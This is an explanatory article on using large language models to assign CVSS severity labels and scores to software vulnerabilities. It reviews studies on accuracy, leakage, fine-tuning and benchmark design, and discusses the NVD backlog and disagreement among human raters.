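# Using large language models to rate software vulnerabilities and suggest repairs

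## Vulnerabilities, severity scores and language models

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to break its security, for example to read private data or take control of the computer running it. Security teams hear of more vulnerabilities than they can repair at once, so they rate each one and try to repair the worst first. Researchers, companies and government agencies are now trying out large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for parts of this work. A model can take a description of a flaw, or the faulty code itself, and return a severity rating, an estimate of how easily an attacker could use the flaw, or advice on repairing it.

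A model's rating is hard to interpret without knowing the scale it uses. Researchers mostly evaluate models by comparing their ratings with those people gave on the same scale, but both the scale and the human raters have known weaknesses.

### From discovery to installed patch

Suppose a researcher finds that a widely used file server copies each incoming message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the message's length. A message that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, which a skilled attacker could use to take over the machine. The researcher writes to the vendor, the company that makes the server, and attaches a proof of concept, an input that demonstrates the vulnerability. The vendor's engineers can rerun it to confirm the flaw and later to check the repair. An exploit is a program or input that actually makes use of a vulnerability.

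The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier, such as CVE-2017-0144. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the programme and the non-profit MITRE maintains it. Vendors, agencies and research bodies can issue identifiers as CVE Numbering Authorities. For each vulnerability, one of these authorities, often the vendor, publishes a CVE record with the identifier and a short description.

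Within about an hour the record also appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Analysts working for NIST then add to it, a step NIST calls enrichment. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), they do four things:

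- They assign a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which sorts vulnerabilities by the kind of mistake behind them. The file server's flaw would be CWE-787, out-of-bounds write, which headed the 2022 list of the most dangerous weaknesses.
- They assign a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
- They list the affected products and versions in a format that other software can read.
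- They add links to public references.

Meanwhile the vendor writes a patch, a change to the code meant to remove the vulnerability. A customer's scanning software compares the programs on the customer's machines with the NVD's product list and flags the file server. An administrator decides how soon to test and install the patch, and the server remains vulnerable until then. US civilian agencies have two weeks to deal with any flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. For most other flaws, the administrator has to decide which to fix first, often starting with the severity score.

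A CVE record and a severity score do not prove that a flaw is real. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from a single online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented records had still reached the NVD, and one record in the batch had the top score of 10.

### Severity, exploitability and risk

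Severity is how serious a vulnerability is in itself, regardless of where the software runs. FIRST, the US-based non-profit that owns CVSS, limits the system's base score to qualities that stay the same over time and across users' settings. The risk to a particular organisation also depends on its setting. For example, a hospital that keeps patient records on an internet-connected file server has much more to lose than a university laboratory that keeps test data on the same server software, cut off from outside networks, even though the vulnerability's severity score is the same for both.

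FIRST warns users not to treat CVSS as a measure of risk, but many do or come close to it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who rate vulnerabilities with CVSS and found that 56% used it in risk assessment and 59% in deciding what to repair first. Only 55% used either of the two optional scores that adjust the base score for changes over time and for the user's own environment.

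Exploitability means how easily someone can exploit a vulnerability, but security people use the word for several different things. It can mean a CVSS subscore calculated from four labels. It can mean a forecast, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System's daily estimate of the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. It can also mean that somebody has built an exploit and shown that it works. A flaw can have the highest possible CVSS exploitability subscore and still attract no attackers, perhaps because hardly anyone runs the program.

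CISA also promotes its own version of the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a decision tree that assigns a priority for repair instead of a numerical score. The analyst considers whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how the damage would affect the organisation's mission and public well-being. The result is one of four labels, ranging from "Track" (repair on the normal schedule) to "Act" (repair as soon as possible).

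Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied CVSS, the exploit forecasts, CISA's decision tree and a fourth index to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found very little agreement among them. Some of this disagreement is expected because the scales measure different things, but a team that switches scales will repair different flaws first.

### How the base score works

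Most published work on automated rating uses CVSS version 3.1. The rater chooses one label for each of eight base metrics, and a formula turns the labels into a score. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights below.

| Base metric | What the rater judges | Labels and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | From how far away an attacker can reach the flaw | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
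| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.50 if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction | Whether another person must take part, say by opening a file | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches past the vulnerable component's own security boundary | Unchanged or Changed (no weight, but it decides which formula applies) |
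| Confidentiality | How much private information the attacker can read | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability | How far the attacker can stop the component from working | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

For flaws with unchanged scope, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* give two subscores and a sum:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

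Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, the base score is zero too, however easy the attack.

An attacker can reach the file server over a network, needs no special conditions, account or help from a user, and can read everything, change everything and shut the server down. The exploitability subscore is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. For the impact subscore, each of the three High labels gives a factor of 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, and 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.085, so the subscore is 6.42 × (1 − 0.085) = 5.87. The two subscores add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

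CVSS also sorts scores into bands: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. The file server's flaw is Critical. Raters usually publish the labels with the score, in a compressed line called a vector string. Each label shrinks to a few letters, so the file server's string has "AV:N" for an Attack Vector of Network and "C:H" for a High loss of confidentiality.

With unchanged scope, exploitability can contribute at most 3.89 points and impact at most 5.87, so impact accounts for about 60% of the scale. Each additional High label adds less to the impact subscore. The first adds 3.60 points, the second 1.58 and the third 0.7.

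A single label can also move a flaw from one severity band to another. If a user had to open a file for the attack to work, the score would fall from 9.8 to 8.8, from Critical to High. If the attacker instead needed local access, it would be 8.4. If the rater decided that the damage spread beyond the server's security boundary, the changed-scope formula would give 10.0. Wunder and colleagues cite earlier critics who saw no empirical or theoretical justification for the formula, and a reader can't tell from the constants why a required click should lower the score by exactly one point here.

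Version 4.0, the newest, drops the Scope metric. Instead, the rater judges confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems affected. The group of metrics that change over time is now called Threat. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification for version 4.0 uses worst-case values for the threat and the user's environment until someone supplies better information, and it adds supplemental metrics that describe a flaw without changing its score. In 2025, Koscinski and colleagues still described version 3 as more widely used.

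### Why agencies want to automate the work

Rating one flaw is quick, with a median time of five minutes in Wunder and colleagues' survey, but the number of flaws makes the work difficult. Jafarikhah and colleagues report that the NVD received 40,009 CVE records in 2024, over 38% more than the year before. In May 2026 the Inspector General's office projected more than 60,000 for the year, but the count had already passed 100,000 by November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

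The NVD fell behind well before that. Its contract for enrichment lapsed in February 2024, and processing nearly stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Office of Inspector General calculated that this would require processing about 6,200 vulnerabilities a month, but NIST had never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 at the start of June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. Enrichment took longer than the one weekday that the office considered reasonable for 34% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue, which attackers were already exploiting.

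In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE record (NIST, 2026). Under the new policy, which still applied late in the year, every record enters the database, but analysts prioritize those that meet certain criteria. The rest are labeled "Lowest Priority". NIST also moved the backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

NIST used to calculate its own severity score for every record. It no longer routinely does so when the numbering authority that submitted the record has supplied one, though users can request a second score by email. In its reply to the Inspector General, NIST said it may still intervene when a submitted score is clearly inconsistent with the CVSS specification or public information.

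Many flaws therefore no longer routinely get a second opinion, and their only official score comes from whoever filed the record, often the company whose product is at fault. NIST officials told the Inspector General's staff that submitters may give biased scores. The Inspector General's office replied that NIST had produced no evidence of bias, and that vendors may know things about their own software that outside analysts cannot see. Both points seem fair.

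NIST now wants software to take over some of the work. It told the Inspector General that it was exploring automated severity scoring, and it has begun building a workflow of AI agents to help enrich records, according to its notice *ITL AI Webinar* (2026). Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026) reports that in August NIST put 30 questions to the public about modernising the database, with responses due by October 13. One question is whether today's severity scoring systems are good enough for an AI-driven environment, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026).

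Even perfect automated scoring would help less with the backlog than people might expect, because NVD analysts spend most of their enrichment time on the lists of affected products, not on severity. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE programme already included a severity score in their submissions, and CISA scored the remainder. Models may be more useful for checking the scores that vendors submit and for rating the flaws that companies find in their own systems. Jafarikhah and colleagues point out that these flaws often have no standard rating.

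### How far human raters agree

People who want to automate scoring also argue that human raters are inconsistent. Wunder and colleagues provide the best-known evidence. They split 196 participants into two groups and had each person rate four flaws from real CVE records. The participants had used CVSS for six and a half years on average.

Participants' choices for some labels were close to chance. One flaw was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and the browser of anyone who visits the page runs it. FIRST's published examples count visiting the page as user interaction, but only 58% of participants chose Required. Their agreement was 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Agreement on Scope was no better. One participant wrote that asking 10 people about it would get "10 coin tosses", and on each of the five flaws where the researchers looked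 at Scope, about 60% chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, mixed in with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% gave at least one of the original flaws a different severity. For any single flaw, between roughly 35% and 55% changed the severity. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while rating were more accurate. About 30% of the full sample had never read those documents.

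These figures probably understate how well people rate vulnerabilities in everyday work, because the researchers chose metrics and flaws that experts had already named as troublesome. In addition, two of the four flaws in the repeat survey were weak protections that some participants did not consider vulnerabilities.

The Office of Inspector General ran a test that avoids this problem. It drew 72 vulnerabilities at random and had two of its three specialists rate each one independently. The two vector strings matched for 8 of the 69 vulnerabilities they managed to analyse, or 12%. This standard is demanding because all eight labels have to agree. Labels that each matched independently about 76% of the time would give the same result. NIST objected that its own analysts get months of training and that it double-checks every score. The office also tried an AI model on the task and found a similar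 level of inconsistency, so automation alone does not make the ratings consistent.

Disagreement over a few labels can change a vulnerability's severity rating from Medium to Critical. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 04/02/2026* (2026) includes the record CVE-2022-40218, which NIST and the numbering authority Patchstack both rated. They agreed on Scope and that an attacker could reach the flaw over a network with no obstacles. Patchstack rated the loss of confidentiality as None and the loss of integrity as Low, while NIST rated both as High because it saw no mention of limiting factors. Patchstack's labels produce a score of 6.5 (Medium), and NIST's produce a score of more than 9 (Critical).

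In that example, NIST assumed the worst where information was missing; nobody misread anything. A language model given the same short description also has to make assumptions about the missing information, and they may differ from NIST's.

This affects how to read any accuracy figure for a model. Jafarikhah and colleagues treat the published label as correct, though they acknowledge that published scores vary somewhat. On a metric where experienced people split 60 to 40, a model can be marked wrong for a label that many of them would have chosen. High accuracy may also show that the model has learned the habits of whoever wrote the labels.

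### What a language model does, and two ways to use one

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds it enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. To rate a vulnerability, the model reads the description and writes labels such as "Attack Vector: Network". An ordinary calculator can then compute the severity score from these labels.

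Prompting means putting the task into the text that the model reads, without changing the model's weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few worked examples, such as descriptions with their correct labels. Jafarikhah and colleagues told their models to act as a cybersecurity expert and to give the eight labels in a fixed format, without an overall score. They tested prompts with zero, two, five and ten examples on 6,000 records, and two examples worked best. They also left out the CVE identifier, because a model with the record in its training data might otherwise reproduce the published labels instead of working them out.

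Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training an existing model further on labelled examples of one task, often thousands of them. The model can then learn patterns that are hard to put into instructions, such as how a particular database treats incomplete descriptions, but it will learn that database's mistakes just as readily. Fine-tuning also takes more work than prompting, because the developer needs a large set of labelled records, computing time, and either the model's weights or a tuning service from the company that owns them. If the scale changes, as it did with CVSS 4.0, a fine-tuned model may need new labels and another round of training, whereas a developer who relies on prompting can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon.

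## Rating severity from a written description

A model that rates severity usually receives only the description in the CVE record. These descriptions are short. Half of those Jafarikhah and colleagues collected had 271 characters or fewer, about two sentences. For the file server, the description might read, "A buffer overflow in the message handler lets remote attackers run arbitrary code by sending a long message."

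A program pastes this text into a prompt that names the eight base metrics and their permitted labels, and the model writes one label for each. Some labels follow from the description's wording. "Remote" points to Network for Attack Vector, and running arbitrary code usually means High for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Other labels depend on what the description leaves out. This one mentions no password or click, so the model has to guess whether the attacker needs neither or the writer didn't say. The program extracts the labels from the answer, and an ordinary calculator applies the CVSS formula to get a score of 9.8.

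Studies differ in how they get labels from the model. Marchiori, Donadel and Conti (2025), in *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?*, wrote text-matching rules to recover labels from answers in the wrong format, such as "Network" where they had asked for "N". Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCVSS*, mostly used a separate prompt for each label and let the model answer "don't know", which they converted to the most severe label, as the NVD recommends. In their best setup, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "don't know" for only about 1% of labels.

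### Why researchers ask for labels

Asking the model for labels lets an analyst check its reasoning, which a bare score of 8.8 does not, although asking for the score directly would be simpler. Sanvito and colleagues point out that the labels determine the score but can't be recovered from it. An analyst who knows that the server requires a login can correct that one label and recalculate the score.

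Small models are also bad at the arithmetic. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) tested Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, by asking for the labels, score and severity band in one answer. Across 2,000 records, the model's written score matched the score calculated from its own labels only 3.4% of the time, and its written band matched its written score 37.0% of the time. Calculating the band from the labels instead raised the share of correct bands from 20.8% to 43.5%.

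Calculating the score from labels doesn't always make it more accurate, though. In the same test, the model's direct scores were off by 1.58 points on average, while the scores calculated from its labels were off by 2.08. A calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes, but it can't correct wrong labels. Direct scores can also be reasonably close. When Marchiori and colleagues asked seven models for a score alone, the best, Qwen 2.5, was off by 1.06 points on average.

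### How often the labels are right

Jafarikhah and colleagues tested six general-purpose models on more than 31,000 CVE records from 2019 onwards, with two worked examples in each prompt and no fine-tuning. GPT-5 did best, matching an average of 79.0% of the published labels across the eight metrics. The averages were 76.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 73.0% for GPT-4o, 66.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 65.8% for Llama 3.3. The paper also lists 66.4% for Grok-3, but Grok-3's eight results average 72.6%, so the listed figure looks like a misprint.

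Some labels are much more common than others, which inflates these averages. A program that ignored the description and always gave the most common label would be right 57.4% of the time.

| Base metric | Always the commonest label | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| Attack Complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% |
| Privileges Required | 49.5% | 71.6% |
| User Interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% |
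| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% |

GPT-5 scored 84.7% on attack complexity, its third-best result, but this was less than one point better than always guessing the same value, and the other five models did worse than that baseline. GPT-5's lowest score was 68.0%, on availability, but always guessing the same value gets only 39.7% there, so the model was getting a good deal of information from the description.

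In many of their mistakes, the models chose the common label. They rated attack vector as Network for flaws that need local access, user interaction as None where a user had to take part, and scope as Unchanged where it had changed. They also confused None with Low for privileges required, and Low with High for confidentiality impact.

### Mistakes that models share

The six models tend to fail on the same records, so a vote among them would correct fewer errors than if their mistakes were unrelated. Jafarikhah and colleagues report that all six gave the wrong availability label for 28.7% of records. Given each model's error rate, unrelated mistakes would coincide on only about 0.4%. The exact overlap is uncertain because the paper's corresponding figure for attack complexity is 17.9%, which can't be a share of all records if GPT-5 was wrong on only 15.3%.

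The researchers then trained further classifiers to combine the six models' answers, using both the labels and how much the models agreed. They tried several kinds of classifier for each metric and kept the best. Average accuracy on records held back for testing rose from 78.55% for GPT-5 alone to 79.54%. The largest gain, on Scope, was about three percentage points.

Six models from five companies may fail together because the published label is itself doubtful, as it often is for Scope. Jafarikhah and colleagues mostly blame the descriptions, which often leave out the privileges, user action or configuration that an attack requires. Part of their evidence is weak because it comes from asking GPT-4o to explain a small sample of its own mistakes, and a model's explanation may have little to do with what caused the mistake. They also found no strong link between a description's length and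 accuracy.

Dixit and colleagues found that severity ratings were more accurate for longer descriptions. Their fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini assigned the right severity band to 61.7% of flaws with descriptions in the shortest quarter, and to about 74% of those with descriptions in the longer half. Many of the shortest descriptions give only a product name and a type of weakness. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5, but no model can read details that were left out of the description, so I expect slower progress here than on tasks where the prompt contains everything needed.

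### From a wrong label to a wrong score

If each of the eight labels were right 79% of the time and the mistakes were independent, all eight would be right in about 15% of records (0.79⁸ ≈ 0.15).

Mistakes cluster in the same records, so the share of records with every label right is probably higher than it would be if mistakes were independent. On a sample of 2,000 records, the fine-tuned model of Dixit and colleagues got 87.5% of individual labels right. If its mistakes were independent, 34% of records would have had every label right, but 48.0% did. On all 36,325 test records, it got every label right for 48.8%, exactly one wrong for 25.5%, two wrong for 12.7% and three or more wrong for 13.0%.

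How much harm a wrong label does depends on which label it is. If the model labels the privileges an attacker needs as low instead of none, the file server's score drops from 9.8 (Critical) to 8.8 (High). Labeling network access as local gives 8.4, and both errors together give 7.8. But if the model wrongly labels the effect on availability as none, the score is 9.1, which is still Critical.

Mistakes can also push scores up. The description of CVE-2024-0003 mentions a malicious user and an administrative service. The NVD concluded that the attacker needs high privileges and scored the flaw 7.2. The fine-tuned model predicted None for the privileges required and got the other seven labels right, which raised the score to 9.8. Dixit and colleagues consider the model's label defensible given the missing details.

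The model rated 7,568 flaws Critical, while the NVD rated 4,800 Critical. Fewer than half of the model's 7,568 were Critical in the NVD, so a team that started with the model's list would spend much of its time on flaws that the NVD rates lower. The researchers recommend that someone check a predicted 9.8 before the flaw is moved to the front of the queue.

### When a model recalls the published score

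Jafarikhah and colleagues left CVE identifiers out of their main prompts so that models could not reproduce memorised published labels, a problem known as leakage. They tested for leakage on 1,000 records from 2024. Adding the CWE type and the affected products to the prompt made little difference to accuracy, but adding the identifier raised it a lot. That gain would disappear for new flaws, which need ratings because nobody has scored them yet.

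Leaving out the identifier doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may also recognise the description's wording. A stricter test uses only records scored after the model's training data ends. Sanvito and colleagues had 875 such records in their test data. GPT-4o got 90.9% of the labels right on these, against 91.5% on the full test set, so memory explains little of its result.

Jafarikhah and colleagues say that Marchiori and colleagues put vulnerability identifiers in their prompts, which would make the results suspect. Marchiori and colleagues describe prompts built from the description, and they tested on 1,000 records from March 2025 onwards so that the models could not have seen them in training. If the dates are right, the models could not have used an identifier to recall a record's rating.

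The results don't look like the models were recalling published labels, either. The best model, Google's Gemma 3, was right 95% of the time on both attack vector and user interaction, but only 48% on privileges and 47% on availability. A model copying published labels should do about equally well on all eight metrics.

Test answers can also leak into the training data. Many CVE descriptions repeat earlier ones almost word for word, so if the training and test records come from the same period, the training set may include a near-copy of a test description along with its labels. Dixit and colleagues reduced this risk by training on records from 2022 and 2023 and testing on those from 2024. Sanvito and colleagues drew both sets from the same 16 months, so their results may be too high.

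### What examples and fine-tuning add

Worked examples seem to help most when they resemble the flaw being rated. Sanvito and colleagues used about 27,000 records that the NVD had scored. With a simple prompt and no examples, GPT-4o got 75.7% of the labels right. Accuracy rose to 91.5% when they added to each prompt the 24 most similar descriptions from the training records, along with their labels.

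Marchiori and colleagues, by contrast, chose three well-known, varied examples and saw no clear improvement. Similar examples probably help because they show how the NVD has rated that kind of flaw before.

Even so, small fine-tuned models did slightly better than GPT-4o in the AutoCVSS tests. ModernBERT, which has about 150 million weights and sorts text into categories instead of writing answers, reached 92.8%. It put 79.2% of flaws in the right severity band, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o with 24 examples.

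Much simpler methods are almost as accurate. Dixit and colleagues counted the words and two-word phrases in each description and fed the counts to a standard statistical classifier. The classifier got all eight labels right for 44.1% of records, 4.7 percentage points below their fine-tuned language model. Much of what these programs learn seems to be which words go with which labels.

Another option is to take different labels from different methods. Marchiori and colleagues converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a conventional classifier on these. The classifier got 73% right on privileges and 77% on availability, far above Gemma 3, but it did worse on attack vector and user interaction. Taking each label from whichever method did better on it gave an average of 83.5%, compared with 81.1% for the classifier alone. This comparison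 is rough, because they tested the language models on 1,000 recent records and the classifier on a fifth of a collection that goes back to 2002.

General-purpose models have a clearer advantage when a scale is new and nobody has labelled enough records to train on. For CVSS 4.0, Sanvito and colleagues had only 38 official examples and used them all for testing. OpenAI's o3-mini got 78.0% of the labels right when the prompt included the full definitions, compared with 56.0% for always choosing the most severe label. A shorter prompt reduced label accuracy to 71.5%, but it also reduced the average error in the resulting scores from 2.10 points to 1.19. With so few examples, one or two large errors could produce this reversal.

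### Why CTIBench scores look high

Reports on new security models often give a single number for severity rating, taken from a set of test questions called CTIBench. In the original test, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024), in *CTIBench*, measured the mean deviation, meaning how far a model's score was from the published score on average. The best model, Gemini 1.5, was off by 1.09 points and the worst, a small Llama 3, by 1.91. Later reports convert this into a number where higher is better:

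CTIBench severity score = 1 − (mean deviation ÷ 10)

Gemini 1.5 would get 0.89 and the small Llama 0.81. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) lists several small models between 0.75 and 0.87. A score of 0.87 means that the model's ratings are off by 1.3 points on average, not that 87% of them are correct. An error of that size is often enough to put a flaw in the wrong severity band.

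The scale is generous because average errors are nowhere near 10 points. For example, AutoCVSS, by Sanvito and colleagues, included a baseline that gives every flaw the most severe labels, and therefore a score of 10. Its scores were off by 2.84 points on average, which would earn 0.72 on this scale, even though it put only 17% of flaws in the right band.

A program that always answered 7.2, the average score in those data, would do better still. The baseline's mean squared error was 11.09. Subtracting 8.04, the square of its mean error, leaves a variance of 3.05, or a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The program's mean absolute error can't be larger than that, so it would score at least 0.82. Several of the small models score lower, though the CTIBench records may be distributed differently.

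A model's severity score also depends on the software that marks its answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on CTIBench and its successor, *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025). AthenaBench's marking program leaves out any severity answer it can't read. When Berriche and colleagues counted those answers as the largest possible error, nine models' scores fell, by a median of 55.9 percentage points. That rule is harsh, but leaving the answers out lets a model get an excellent score from only a few readable ones. The models' severity rankings also differed by up to five places between the two benchmarks.

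Some models may have trained on CTIBench's severity questions. Weerawardhena and colleagues found 73% to 83% of these questions, depending on the search method, in Primus-Reasoning, a public training dataset built using CTIBench tasks.

### Rating early reports and showing the evidence

A flaw may be public in a bug report for weeks before it has a polished CVE description. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, matched 5,581 vulnerabilities with early reports that appeared an average of 38 days before the official score. These reports are long and untidy, and their writers are often unsure what the problem is. A small model trained on NVD descriptions was off by 0.89 points on such descriptions and by 1.31 points on the early reports.

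The paper's system first discards irrelevant sentences and reports of ordinary bugs. A large language model then assigns the four exploitability labels, and a small fine-tuned model assigns scope and the three impact labels. The system's error was 0.72 points on 851 test reports. Some of its improvement over the comparison model must come from being designed and trained for early reports, which the comparison model was not trained on.

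Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also used bug reports, 6,446 in total, in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, but they wanted the model to justify each label so that an analyst could check it. They first looked at why general-purpose models make mistakes. Their test reports included 72 cases of stored cross-site scripting, for which the official CVSS guidance sets Scope to Changed, because the flaw is in the web server but the planted code runs in the visitor's browser. Without examples, the best of three models got 11 of the 72 right. In one case the model described the attack correctly but misapplied Scope, choosing Unchanged because the same organisation controlled both the server and the page.

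To teach a model the scale, the researchers gave a large model each report and its correct labels and had it write out the clues and reasoning behind each label. This produced about 51,600 explanations. They set aside a fifth of the reports for validation and testing and fine-tuned a much smaller Llama model on the explanations for the rest. They then trained it further by rewarding labels close to the correct one. Before the small model rates a report, other models summarise any screenshots, long code excerpts and background on the affected project.

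Pan and colleagues measured the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of assigned labels that were correct) with recall (the share of correct labels that the model found). The average F1 for the eight labels was 0.874, compared with 0.831 for an earlier specialised system. F1 for the severity band was lower, at 0.672, again because small label errors added up. A version trained to give labels without reasoning did worse on both, at 0.839 and 0.566.

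Because the training explanations started from the answer, the model may have learned to produce convincing arguments for any label, including a wrong one. Pan and colleagues had eight security practitioners examine 320 of the model's labels and the evidence for them. The practitioners found the evidence useful for 275 of the 284 correct labels. They still chose the correct label in 12 of the 36 cases where the model was wrong, which the researchers take as a sign that the evidence is unlikely to mislead people. That seems optimistic, since the practitioners missed the correct label in the other 24 cases, although the researchers concluded that in 18 of these the public information was not enough to determine the label or the NVD's own label might be wrong. Everyone also saw the model's answer, so the study can't show how they would have done without it.

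## Rating severity from source code

A company that finds a flaw in its own program may need a severity rating before anyone has written a description. The model then has to work from the vulnerable function, the block of code that contains the flaw. Without a CVE description, which usually includes what an attacker could achieve, such as running arbitrary code, the model has to infer the consequences from the function itself.

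In the file server, the function copies a message into memory without checking its length, which is enough to recognise a buffer overflow. But the code that requires a password is probably in another function, and a configuration file may set which machines can connect. The labels for privileges and attack vector depend on that missing information.

*CoSA* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2020-21050, a buffer overflow in the image library libsixel. The NVD labelled its attack vector Network. The vulnerable function decodes GIF images from bytes already in memory, and neither the function nor the patch shows where the bytes came from, so an analyst who read only those might assume a local file. A function further up the call chain has an option to skip certificate checks on encrypted web connections, which suggests that the library can download images.

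Their system, CoSA, looks for this kind of evidence. GPT-4.1 reads the functions that call the vulnerable one for clues about how an attacker could reach it, and the functions that it calls for clues about the damage. It summarises the evidence for each base metric, and a small fine-tuned model assigns the labels. CoSA put 47.2% of flaws in the right severity band, compared with 41.3% for UniXcoder, a small trained model given only the vulnerable function. Language models prompted without further training, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, got between 15% and 35% right.

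The benefit of the extra code is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with three test sets of 84 flaws each, so CoSA's lead over UniXcoder would be 15 flaws out of 252. CoSA also did worse than UniXcoder on attack vector (67.9% against 73.4%), the label at issue in the libsixel example.

### Ten small models, with and without fine-tuning

*LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (Sultana, Afreen and Eisty, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning helps small open models, and whether models specialised in code do better than general ones. It compares five pairs of general and code-specialised models: Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama; Gemma and CodeGemma; Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder; Mistral and Codestral; and a small version of DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek Coder. Codestral has 22 billion weights, and the others have about 7 or 8 billion each.

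The models had to detect vulnerabilities, rate them and write repairs. They rated severity as Low, Medium or High, with High covering every score from 7.0 up. They used the same three levels to rate access complexity, a label from CVSS version 2 for how difficult an attack is. The data for both ratings came from Big-Vul, a public collection of C and C++ functions linked to CVE records. Few-shot prompts for the two rating tasks contained three worked examples, one from each class.

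However, the prompts included the flaw's description and CWE type as well as its code, and the fine-tuning data kept the commit message, the developer's note on the fix. Someone rating a newly found flaw would have no commit message and probably no description.

For training, the researchers used low-rank fine-tuning, which makes it possible to tune a model of this size on a single graphics processor. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original table alone and learns a correction, which it builds by multiplying two much thinner tables:

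New table = original table + scale × (tall, narrow table × short, wide table)

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Sultana and colleagues used rank 8, so the narrow table has 8 columns and the wide one has 8 rows. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in these two tables, 0.4% as many as in the original. This limits how much the model can change, but a small correction is often enough for it to learn a set of labels and an answer format.

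The table gives the average F1 for each pair.

| Pair | Severity, zero-shot | Severity, few-shot | Severity, fine-tuned | Access complexity, zero-shot | Access complexity, few-shot | Access complexity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Gemma | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
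| Mistral | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

Individual fine-tuned models ranged from 0.63 (Codestral) to 0.84 (Mistral) on severity, and from 0.71 to 0.79 on access complexity.

The researchers balanced the three classes, so random guessing would score about 0.33. Without examples, then, the models rated severity about as well as chance, even with a description in the prompt. Formatting may explain some of the low scores, because the models often wrote long explanations and occasionally gave no usable answer, and the researchers extracted the ratings with text-matching rules. Fine-tuning teaches the expected format as well as the task, so better judgement may account for only part of the gain.

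The paper also doesn't describe a split between training and test data, so overlap is hard to rule out. In a master's thesis on rating flaws from code and descriptions together, Jalili Torkamani (2025) reports that fine-tuning improved severity assessment by 17.68% over the baseline, a much smaller gain.

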